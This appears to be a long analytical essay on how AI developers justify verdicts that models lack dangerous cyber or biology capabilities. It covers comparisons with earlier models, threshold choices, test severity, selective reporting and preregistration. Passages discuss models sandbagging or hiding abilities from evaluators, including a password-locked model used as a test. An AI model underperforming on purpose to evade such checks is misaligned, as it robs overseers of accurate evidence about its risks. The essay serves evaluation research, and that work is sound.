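Anthropic has repeatedly judged a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 argued that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the research threshold because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in research ability. Mythos 5.1 then showed modest gains in biology over both Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1.

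The argument for Sonnet 5 is the strongest of these. If a stronger model is below the threshold, a model that is weaker in every relevant way must be below it too. The remaining risk is that the weaker model has an unusual skill that the tests do not cover. The argument is weaker when the new model is "comparable" or "slightly above", because small differences accumulate. If each model in a series solved five percentage points more of a set of expert tasks than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but the fifth model would be 20 points ahead of the first. Anthropic could prevent this drift by comparing every new model with the same fixed reference model as well as with the latest one.

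Comparisons also depend on details of the tests. When Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, the order of two models reversed:

| Model | Score with the old software | Score with the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful, which is probably right. A developer therefore cannot base a verdict on one model doing slightly worse than another on this test.

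### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves its Critical level for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, a model qualifies if it can either independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems or carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction. Weak results on one criterion therefore cannot cancel strong results on the other.

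On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, which showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in programming as an autonomous agent.

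"Cannot rule out" means only that OpenAI no longer had a convincing case that Astra was below the threshold. This conclusion had immediate consequences. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

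A developer can justify acting this early by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $c$ be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, $h$ the harm from leaving out safeguards that were needed, and $p$ the probability that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards prevent the harm, the developer should apply them when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If the harm would be ten times the cost, this happens at a probability of only 9%. OpenAI would not have needed to think that Astra was probably Critical in order to slow down.

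On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence about Astra as preliminary. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra qualified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the change to further evidence and additional evaluations. It says that, with the right tools and access, Astra could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This is the first of the two ways to qualify, so the decision did not require a complete attack on a hardened target.

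The two verdicts require different kinds of evidence. Doubts about elicitation or saturated tests can be enough for "cannot rule out", but only successes can establish that a model has the capability. The word "many" means that one flaw in one system would not be enough. OpenAI defines the threshold by what a model can do rather than by a benchmark score, which avoids some of the problems of proxy tasks. It also means that outsiders cannot check the decision unless they know what Astra attacked, how well protected the target was and how much help the model had.

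Astra's later success on the Zero Energy network gives the decision some support. The result is relevant mainly to the second way to qualify, and it is only partial evidence there because the attempts began inside the network and no security team opposed them.

Acting on caution had drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that faced no such drawbacks could designate every model Critical, which would make the designation uninformative.

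### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework, it defined a Critical Capability Level as the minimum capability a model would need to play a role in severe harm. It said it would run "early warning evaluations" often enough to find out that a model was approaching such a level before the model reached it.

An alert threshold sits below the critical level, so an alert does not establish that a model is dangerous. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, provides for further assessment of a flagged model, and its response plans centre on protecting the model's weights from theft and preventing misuse once it is in use. A result below the alert threshold has a stronger effect, because the model then counts as safe on that capability until the next test.

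This depends on how fast capability can grow between tests. Let $A$ be the alert threshold, $C$ the critical level and $g$ the growth in capability per month. Let $\Delta$ be the number of months between tests and $L$ the number needed to prepare safeguards. In the worst case a model scores just under $A$, so the developer notices nothing for another $\Delta$ months and then needs $L$ more. To be ready in time, it needs

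$$C - A \ge g(\Delta + L)$$

The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If a developer tests every six months and needs three months to prepare safeguards, that length could double 1.9 times, or grow by a factor of about 3.8, before the safeguards are ready. If the danger began with attacks that take experts 20 hours, the alert would have to be set at tasks that take them a little over five hours.

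Even a large gap protects only against steady growth in capability. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, results on Zero Energy went from no complete attacks to consistent success, so an alert based on complete attacks would have given OpenAI no warning. DeepMind would do better with tests that give partial credit, which could show progress before the first full success. Weak elicitation also uses up part of the gap without anyone knowing, because it lowers the measured score.

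DeepMind has since added an earlier stage, called Tracked Capability Levels, in version 3.1 of its framework, which its *Frontier Safety* page dates to 17 April 2026. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. One of the levels in the new *Frontier Safety Framework* covers stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities in DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a graded response, less depends on a single threshold, so a small error in a score should matter less.

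Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out five months before that change. It covers four risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation. DeepMind still described its approach to misalignment, the concern in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, as exploratory.

### Do the results support the verdicts?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) criticized how developers reason from tests to safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published test results as evidence that their models were not too dangerous. But the models often seemed to perform well on the tests, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and the companies usually did not explain why such results indicated safety. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*,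 Stein-Perlman wrote, for example, that he found no justification for OpenAI's claim that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats.

The objection is that the developer hasn't shown how the scores support its verdict, which may still be true. Someone might accept that a model is below a threshold without using the published scores, because it resembles a predecessor that caused no disaster. The scores support the verdict only if a safe model is more likely to get them than a dangerous one. A safe or a dangerous model could beat experts at virology questions, so the developer has to say what a dangerous model would have done differently.

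Stein-Perlman also claimed that the companies weren't bringing out their models' full ability in tests, and that they shared too little information for outsiders to judge the shortfall. He was unsure how much this mattered, and commented under his own post that dangerous capability tests might not really be important. Their importance depends on whether companies act on the results, as OpenAI clearly did when it decided to slow Astra's development.

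Developers have a reasonable case for judging the evidence as a whole. Anthropic points out that making a weapon is a long process with many bottlenecks that each require knowledge and skill, so answers to isolated questions don't reliably predict success. Human experts can notice that a plan rests on a guessed figure, which an automatic grader may miss. A fixed formula would have given the DNA screening test full weight even after Anthropic had good reason to distrust it. And when a company has already applied the safeguards that a threshold requires, it gains little by establishing exactly whether the model crossed it.

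These are good reasons to use judgement, but a developer should still explain it. Judgement is hard to reproduce, and the ratings from the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 spanned almost the whole scale. A developer could ask experts to record their verdicts separately before discussing them, and publish the spread of verdicts along with the conclusion.

Anthropic's reports had improved by September 2026, whether or not the criticism had any influence. For Mythos 5.1, it published the notable score for each automated test, the experts' rubric with their individual ratings, and the weaknesses it considered disqualifying. It also stopped claiming that strong virology results indicated a lack of CB-1 capability. It explained that it had done much of the testing on an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because the final version's refusals would have lowered the scores. Even the earlier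 version sometimes refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Other researchers have tried to standardise what developers disclose. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a checklist of the information outsiders need to review a chemical or biological test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Better disclosure lets outsiders check each result, but they also need to know how the developer uses the results to reach a verdict. Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" of Mythos 5.1. To test that reasoning on the next model, a reviewer would need to know in advance which weaknesses are enough to keep a model below the threshold and how much improvement would count as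 overcoming them.

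## When does a flexible set of tests become unfalsifiable?

A developer that hasn't said which results would change its verdict may be able to defend that verdict against any result. Suppose M's developer claims that M poses no realistic danger to a well-run company. If M fails a test, the developer counts that as support. If M passes, the developer can reply that the test was unrealistic, or that a well-run company would have noticed the attack. The claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible result would count against it, because the developer can redefine "realistic" and "well-run" to fit any result.

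Suppose the developer claims that M cannot complete the 25-step simulated attack in ten attempts. One success would refute that. But if M succeeded, the developer could say it had meant a network with a security team on duty, and if M then got past a security team, the developer could add another condition. Each version can be tested, but no result would make the developer give up the claim.

In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1962) found one of these faults in Freud's and Adler's theories and the other in Marx's theory of history. Freud's and Adler's theories could each explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child. No human behaviour could contradict them. Marx's theory made testable predictions, but when these failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them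 agree.

A reviewer can recognise an unfalsifiable claim by reading it. A rescued claim is harder to spot because its latest version looks testable, so the reviewer has to know what the developer claimed earlier.

Rescuing a theory from a failed prediction is sometimes justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of Uranus, which did not move as Newton's laws seemed to predict. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. They found Neptune there in 1846. Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, proposed a test for a series of such revisions. The series is progressive if each revision predicts something new and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise.

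Someone who believed in early 2026 that no AI model could take over a company network could have replied, when Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, that models succeed only against weakly defended networks. That revision made a new prediction, that models would fail on the better-defended Zero Energy, and the prediction was wrong. The person might now say that models need a starting point inside the network, which AISI plans to test. By Lakatos's standard, this series of revisions is degenerating so far, but each revision still makes a prediction that a test could prove wrong. If the person had instead replied that no simulation resembles a real company, the reply would not have predicted any test result.

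According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos thought that scientists could reasonably keep working on a refuted theory, and that a degenerating programme could recover. This is good advice for researchers, who can wait, but it is less useful for a safety case, where someone has to decide on a particular day whether to release the model.

### How likely were the tests to find a problem?

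Even a claim that could be refuted may never have been in much danger of refutation. The psychologist Paul Meehl wanted theories to make risky predictions, which would probably fail if the theory were false. One consequence, described in Wikipedia's *Statistical hypothesis test*, is that a more precise experiment is a more severe test of a theory that predicts no effect, but a less severe test of one that predicts only some effect, because a large enough experiment will find a small difference almost anywhere. A bigger trial is therefore a more severe test of the claim that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. The 2025 biology trial was too small to test that claim severely.

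The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were false. Mayo (2024) calls that probability the severity of the test. Similarly, Mayo (2004) holds that a test gives a good indication that an error is absent only if it would very probably have detected the error if it were present. In an inability argument, the error to detect is a dangerous model that looks harmless. The severity of the developer's testing is the probability that its whole procedure would have flagged such a model. That procedure includes the rule for combining the tests and anything the developer does after seeing the results.

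### The arithmetic of combination rules

Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests. A dangerous model passes each with probability 0.8, and a harmless one passes each with probability 0.05, perhaps because of leaked answers or a faulty scoring program. If the developer calls the model safe unless it passes all ten, the chance of clearing a dangerous model is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The severity is therefore only 11%. Even if this rule cleared every harmless model, a verdict of "safe" would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.89, or about 1.12. That verdict would raise someone's confidence that the model was harmless from 50% to about 53%, even though each of the ten tests is quite good on its own.

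If the developer instead calls the model dangerous when it passes any test, a dangerous model gets through only by failing all ten, which has a probability of 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. But a harmless model now has a 40% chance of passing at least one test by accident. A rule between these extremes does much better than either at avoiding both kinds of mistake:

| The model counts as dangerous if it passes | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models flagged | Likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict |
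|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests | 89% | Almost none | 1.12 |
| At least three tests | 0.008% | 1.2% | About 12,700 |
| Any test | 0.00001% | 40% | About 5.8 million |

Requiring three passes makes sense only while the developer can't tell genuine passes from accidental ones, because a single genuine pass refutes a claim of inability.

These figures assume independence, which overlapping tests don't have. To see how overlap changes them, suppose that with probability $\rho$ a shared factor decides all ten results together, so that the model passes either every test or none. Otherwise the results are independent. If a model passes each test with probability $p$, any two results have a correlation of $\rho$, and

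$$P(\text{passes all}) = \rho p + (1-\rho)p^{10}$$

$$P(\text{passes none}) = \rho(1-p) + (1-\rho)(1-p)^{10}$$

Each test on its own is as accurate as before. The two extreme rules change in opposite directions:

| Correlation | "All" rule clears a dangerous model | "Any" rule clears a dangerous model | "Any" rule flags a harmless model | Ratio for "safe", "all" rule | Ratio for "safe", "any" rule |
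|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.00001% | 40% | 1.12 | 5.8 million |
| 0.2 | 75% | 4% | 33% | 1.3 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 10% | 23% | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 4.75 | 4.75 |

With a correlation of 1, the ten tests are effectively one test, and the choice of rule makes no difference. As correlation rises, the "all" rule improves because a dangerous model is less likely to go unflagged after failing a single test. The "any" rule raises fewer false alarms but loses nearly all of its apparent strength. A correlation of only 0.2 reduces its likelihood ratio from millions to 17. The three-pass rule has a ratio of about 24 at that correlation and flags just 2% of harmless models.

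### Choices that rescue a safety claim

The calculations above hold only if the developer chose the tests, thresholds and rule without regard to the results. Mayo (2025) observes that flexibility makes it easy for researchers to find an impressive effect that isn't real. A developer that wants to show that a model lacks a capability can use the same flexibility to find a low score. The developer doesn't have to be dishonest to do this, because each of the choices below can have a respectable reason.

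#### Reporting only some tests

Suppose a developer runs 30 independent tests of the kind just described and publishes three that the model failed. A reader who thinks these were the only tests will calculate a likelihood ratio of $(0.95/0.2)^3$, or about 107, in favour of the model being harmless. But a dangerous model has a 96% chance of failing at least three of the 30 tests, so the developer could almost always have published such a report, and the true ratio is about 1.05.

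#### Setting the threshold after seeing the score

M solved 18 of the 40 exercises in its first set. Suppose a dangerous model would solve 60% of such exercises on average. If the developer had set the danger threshold at 20 or more beforehand, a dangerous model would have had about a 7% chance of scoring below it. If the developer instead sets the threshold after seeing the score, and puts it two exercises higher, a dangerous model is certain to score below it.

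Developers can do this because their official thresholds are not test scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract, so a developer has to translate them into a pass condition on a set of tests, with a safety buffer. Clymer and colleagues regard tests of dangerous capability as cautious evidence only if the developer demonstrates a large safety margin. A developer that moves the threshold after testing can make this margin as large as it wants.

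#### Adding a harder test when the model passes one

Suppose the developer responds to each pass by writing another test, and stops when the model fails. If a dangerous model passes each test with probability 0.8, its first failure will come on the fifth test on average. The chance of at least one failure is 89% within ten tests and 99% within 20. The developer can then present the last test as the one that matters. The claim that the model is not dangerous survives because the developer stops counting the earlier passes. The harder tests are not at fault, and they may be better than the old ones.

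#### Changing the combination rule

A developer that planned to treat any pass as dangerous might see M pass two tests and then decide that three passes would be a more sensible limit. If M had passed five, the developer might have preferred a majority. Each of these rules is defensible, but a developer that would always move the limit just above the result is in effect using the rule "safe unless M passes every test", whatever rule it reports, and its testing has a severity of 11%.

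#### Explaining away passes but not failures

The developer looks for leaked answers and scoring errors whenever the model passes, but accepts every failure without checking. Suppose it wrongly dismisses 90% of a dangerous model's genuine passes. The model's chance of a recorded pass on each test then falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and even the strict "any" rule clears it 43% of the time.

Mayo's *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018) describes a medical scandal of this kind. Researchers at Duke University had built a model to predict which chemotherapy would work for each cancer patient, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it between 2007 and 2010. A student had raised concerns that the researchers removed over half of the data, keeping only the samples that fitted the model best. When outside statisticians kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were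 no better than chance. One of the model's creators dismissed this result because the statisticians had not used his method. An AI developer could similarly dismiss outside evaluators' results by saying that they had used the wrong agent software.

There is a respectable case for doubting passes more than failures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's view that a model that fails a test of dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This is often right about the strength of the evidence, but passes can't be worth nothing if failures are worth something. The probability of danger before a test is an average of the probabilities after each possible result:

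$$P(D) = P(D\mid\text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(D\mid\text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

If failing a test would lower the probability that a model is dangerous, passing it must raise that probability. For example, 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones might pass an easy test. If the probability of danger starts at 50%, a failure lowers it to about 2%, while a pass raises it only to 62%. The failure is much stronger evidence, as Righetti says, but a developer that would have cited a failure as evidence of safety can't report that a pass is no evidence of danger.

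### How much can selection change a result?

Researchers have measured some of these effects on ordinary benchmarks, where the aim is usually to look good. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, compared 13 methods for predicting quantities such as sales and traffic. They ranked every method on many combinations of datasets and asked how many methods could look like winners if someone chose the datasets to suit them:

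| Datasets chosen | Methods that could look best | Methods that could look like one of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | Not stated | 77% |

Studies in this field typically use three to six datasets. Using six instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. However, two of the methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and an author could still have chosen five datasets that made either one look best.

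*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) uses a deliberately bad method to show how selecting datasets can mislead. The method deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. It beat the standard method on all 20 selected datasets but did badly across the full archive. The paper also quotes a real study that used 48 of 85 available datasets, and notes that outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose them before or after seeing the results.

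A company can also select results by keeping the benchmark fixed and choosing among versions of its model. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several versions there privately and publish only the best score. In early 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

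To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores were consistent with each other because their margins of error overlapped. They were, but this doesn't answer the criticism that a company can publish its best score, which is likely to be inflated by chance. If we treat the margins, about 20 points either way, as 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about ten points, and we would expect the best of 27 identical copies to score about 20 points too high.

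LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates a smaller effect of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that the bias disappears as people vote on the released model, and that any company may test several versions. The two estimates need not conflict, because the effect shrinks with more votes, which leave less room for luck. LMArena has an interest in defending its leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

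Only part of this applies to safety claims. The studies show how much selecting tests can affect a result, but not how often AI developers do this when they test for danger. The percentages don't carry over either. If six of 13 forecasting methods could each be presented as the best overall, most of those claims must be wrong because only one method can be the best, but claims that 13 AI models are harmless could all be true.

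Developers also have mixed incentives. A company that wants a low hacking score usually also wants a high programming score to advertise, and a high programming score makes a low hacking score less believable. In one respect, though, a safety claim is easier to protect from refutation than a place on a leaderboard. New votes can correct a lucky leaderboard score, but more attempts at a badly chosen safety test only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

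### When is it legitimate to change the tests?

Replacing M's nearly saturated question sets is sensible, and a developer could argue that a rule against changing tests would leave it with useless ones. The replacement is like the search for Neptune if the developer first says what result on the new test would indicate danger and then runs the test, knowing it could get that result.

Replacing the old test does not cancel what it showed. Suppose the developer said last year that M would need stronger safeguards if it scored 80% or higher on the first question set. M scored 84%, so it still needs those safeguards. The developer may later find good evidence that the questions were a poor guide to hacking ability, but saturation is not such evidence, because it means that models have become good at the questions, which is what the test was supposed to detect.

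Defenders of expert judgement can also reasonably reply that no rule written in advance can foresee everything. A rule that counted correct answers would have given GPT-5.6 Sol credit for extracting hidden source code, whereas an evaluator who reads the record can see what the model did. Mayo accepts that researchers can sometimes use the same data to form a claim and to test it stringently. She also warns that stating a hypothesis in advance doesn't prevent bias.

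The explanation must still be one that could have turned out wrong. Suppose M passes an exercise and its developer suspects that M found the solution online. If the log shows M opening a page with the solution before its first attempt, the developer has good grounds to discount the pass. If the log shows no such page, the developer might say that M must have seen the solution in training, which it can check by giving M newly written exercises. If M passes those too and the developer moves on to a third explanation that nobody can check, it has stopped testing the claim.

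Even when experts use their judgement honestly, we usually have no idea how often a panel of them would call a dangerous model safe, because hardly anyone has tested such panels on cases with known answers. By contrast, we can calculate that the "any" rule would miss one dangerous model in ten million under stated assumptions. Without a similar estimate for the panel, a reviewer can't tell whether its verdict rests on a severe test.

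### Applying the same standard to claims of danger

Critics can also make a claim unfalsifiable. Suppose a critic says that M is dangerous and treats every pass as proof and every failure as sandbagging or weak elicitation. No test result could change the critic's mind. The explanation for the failures may be correct, but the critic should say what would count against it. For example, the critic might agree that sandbagging would be less likely if training a copy of M on the exercises barely improved its score.

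Selective reporting can just as easily make a harmless model look dangerous. If a critic runs 50 independent tests and a harmless model passes each with probability 0.05, it will pass at least one 92% of the time. A report that mentions only the pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.08 in favour of danger, making it about as weak as the "safe" verdict from the developer who requires all ten passes. Vague predictions are also too easy to satisfy. The prediction that "AI gives novices some help with biology" will almost certainly hold up in a large enough trial, but "AI raises their success rate from 7% to at least 20%" could easily fail.

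A genuine pass also establishes less than some critics want. John Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that we can't infer how likely a system is to use a capability from the fact that it has it. If M can take over a network, the inability argument fails, but the claim that M will do so needs separate evidence, such as tests of how it behaves under particular incentives.

Barnett and Thiergart's view can be refuted, although it may seem that no test could do so. They want development to stop when developers can't justify the assumptions behind their tests, and they doubt that anyone can yet do so for autonomous harm. On this view, M could fail every available test and still not be shown to be safe. They are claiming that nobody has shown M to be safe, which is different from claiming that M is dangerous. Someone could refute their claim by finding a reliable way to measure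 the limits of what a model can do.

Developers and critics should meet the same standard of evidence, but a lack of evidence can count against one side more than the other. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove models dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk sectors. If neither M's developer nor its critics have tested their claims severely, Righetti's assumption would allow the release and Miotti and Wasil's would block it. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil propose, so a developer whose tests could not have found a problem has not yet given a reason to release the model.

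## What keeps a set of tests open to refutation?

A developer can't rescue its claim by changing the tests, the thresholds or the combination rule if it committed to all three before it saw any results. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences call this preregistration. They file a dated plan in a place where they can't quietly edit it later. M's developer would have to register more than a list of benchmarks:

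| What the developer registers | Example for M | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and versions | Three named exercise sets and the 25-step simulated network | Report only the tests that M failed |
| Conditions | The agent software, the token budget and ten attempts | Stop testing when the results look good |
| Thresholds | 20 of 40 exercises | Set the limit just above M's score |
| Combination rule | M counts as dangerous if it passes any test | Switch to a majority rule |
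| Exclusions | Repeat an attempt only if the software crashes | Discard inconvenient successes |
| Refutation | One complete takeover ends the claim | Add a new condition to the claim |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also proposes that developers register the lowest rate of dangerous behaviour that their tests must be able to detect. If M's developer had named a 5% success rate, a reviewer could have seen that ten attempts on the simulated network were too few, because excluding a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 failures in a row.

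The exclusion rules can change a score considerably. Suppose ten of M's 22 failures in the first exercise set were refusals. If refusals count as failures, M solved 18 of 40 exercises, or 45%. If the developer leaves them out, M solved 18 of 30, or 60%. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to choose between such treatments in advance. Researchers must also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, because someone who tested fifteen prompts may have registered the one that gave the result they wanted.

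Registering a test plan costs little money, but publishing it could reveal sensitive details about weapons or attacks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes that government AI safety institutes keep confidential registries and have independent experts review the methods before testing starts.

### Does registration work?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, so there is little direct evidence of its effect in AI. Zhu's study of benchmark correlations provides one example. Its result narrowly missed the limit of 15 percentage points, and if Zhu had been free to lower that limit to 14 afterwards, the paper could have reported a success.

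Medicine has much more experience than AI evaluation with registering studies in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

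That perfect split is also the study's main weakness, because anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparison treatments as the explanation. They don't claim that registration caused the fall.

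One of their findings does point to registration. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, at least 48% of these trials could have reported success, close to the 57% among the earlier trials.

A second study, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This comparison is less affected by changes over time, but researchers who don't register their trials may be careless in other ways too.

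These findings apply only partly to safety cases. A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, whereas a developer making an inability argument hopes to find none, and a small or clumsy test makes an effect easier to miss. Registration wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could register such a test and follow its plan exactly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore sets two rules. The study must have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and the developer may claim no important effect only if the plausible range for the effect lies entirely within limits it set beforehand. The 2025 biology trial would have failed the second rule if its limit had been a doubling of novices' success rate, because its plausible range extended to 2.62 times.

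### Reporting every run and letting outsiders choose

Registration covers what a developer plans to do, but readers also need to know what it actually did, including pilot runs and tests added later. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers to report the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores and the results under other test conditions. They expect the average and maximum scores to be the most useful in most cases, and the maximum can matter more because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Developers should also state which scores would rule a capability in or out, whether they chose those scores before testing, and what would falsify their overall conclusion. If details are too hazardous to publish, developers can show them to an independent body and include its statement in the report.

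McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could meet the standard with badly designed tests. Full reporting is also hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see runs the developer never mentions. A dishonest developer could test M privately and then register the tests it knows M will fail.

Selective reporting is much harder when an outsider chooses the tests. In the earlier example, a developer ran 30 tests and published three failures. Suppose instead that an outsider picks three of the 30 at random before anyone runs them. A dangerous model would fail all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The likelihood ratio for three failures rises from about 1.05 to 107, although the tests are the same.

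The outside body can also keep its test questions secret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies hold such tests under controlled access, which helps keep the questions out of training data. But fewer people can then check the questions for mistakes. OpenAI found the faults in two programming benchmarks by having engineers read individual problems, and faults in a secret test could go unnoticed for longer. The outside body could reduce this risk by publishing questions once it retires them. It also needs enough access to bring out M's full ability, or its tests will have the same weaknesses as the developer's.

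### Using overlap to check a missing score

Overlap makes a set of low scores worth less than it seems, but it also makes selective reporting easier to catch. Suppose M's developer states before testing how its exercise sets have related to one another across earlier models. Each set has an average score of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and any two have a correlation of $r$. This is a small nomological network. The developer then reports M's 45% on the first set but leaves out the third. If $x$ is the reported score, the prediction for the missing score and its standard deviation are

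$$\hat{y} = 50 + r(x-50), \qquad s = 25\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The stronger the correlation, the narrower the range in which the missing score should fall:

| Correlation | Predicted score on the missing set | 95% range | How far the lowest of five scores falls below M's usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45.5% | 24% to 67% | 9 points |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 5% to 90% | 21 points |
| 0 | 50% | 1% to 99% | 29 points |

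Suppose an outsider now runs the third set and M scores 80%. With a correlation of 0.9, a score that high should occur only about once in 1,300 cases, so the developer would need to explain it. The outsider learns little if the correlation is 0.5, because 80% is then within the expected range.

The last column shows what a developer could gain by running five sets and reporting only the lowest score. When the sets overlap strongly, M does about equally well on all of them, so reporting only the lowest score lowers the result by only about nine points on average. Strong overlap therefore reduces the gain from hiding scores, and it also makes a hidden score easier to detect.

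The developer has to state the relations in advance, because otherwise it could reply that the third set measures something else. Even an honest explanation may weaken the developer's case, because if M really is an exception to the usual relation, its low score on one set is weak evidence of its ability on the others. The outsider should also repeat the first set with the outsider's own software. If M scores far above 45% on that set too, the developer's elicitation was probably weak, and the missing score may have been an innocent omission.

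This check can't reveal a fault that lowers every score by a similar amount, such as consistent sandbagging.

### Positive controls

A biologist who tests a sample for a virus also tests a positive control, a second sample that is known to contain the virus. If the control tests negative, a negative result from the first sample is no evidence that the virus is absent. M's developer could use a positive control by running its tests on another model that it knows can attack networks, as suggested earlier.

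Positive controls also show how often capable models fail, which the developer needs to know to calculate a likelihood ratio. When $n$ different capable systems all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that this failure rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With three systems, the limit is 63%, so the developer can rely on a ratio of only 1/0.63, or about 1.6, for each failure. With ten systems, the limit is 26% and the ratio is 3.9. To support a ratio of 20, the developer would need 59 capable systems that resemble M in whatever affects the test. Running one capable model 59 times would show only how reliably that model passes. Positive controls are therefore a very good way to expose a broken test, but they can rarely prove that a test is highly sensitive.

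The choice of control determines which faults the developer can find. If human professionals complete the simulated network through the same interface, the task is possible, but the software may still handicap an AI model. A rival model's success would show that the software doesn't prevent an AI model from succeeding, but it would not rule out sandbagging by M. To test whether evaluators could find a hidden ability, the developer could train a copy of M to solve the exercises only when the prompt contains a password, then ask evaluators who don't know the password to get the copy to solve them. If they fail, they might also miss an ability that M was hiding, although an ability that M hid without such training could be easier or harder to find.

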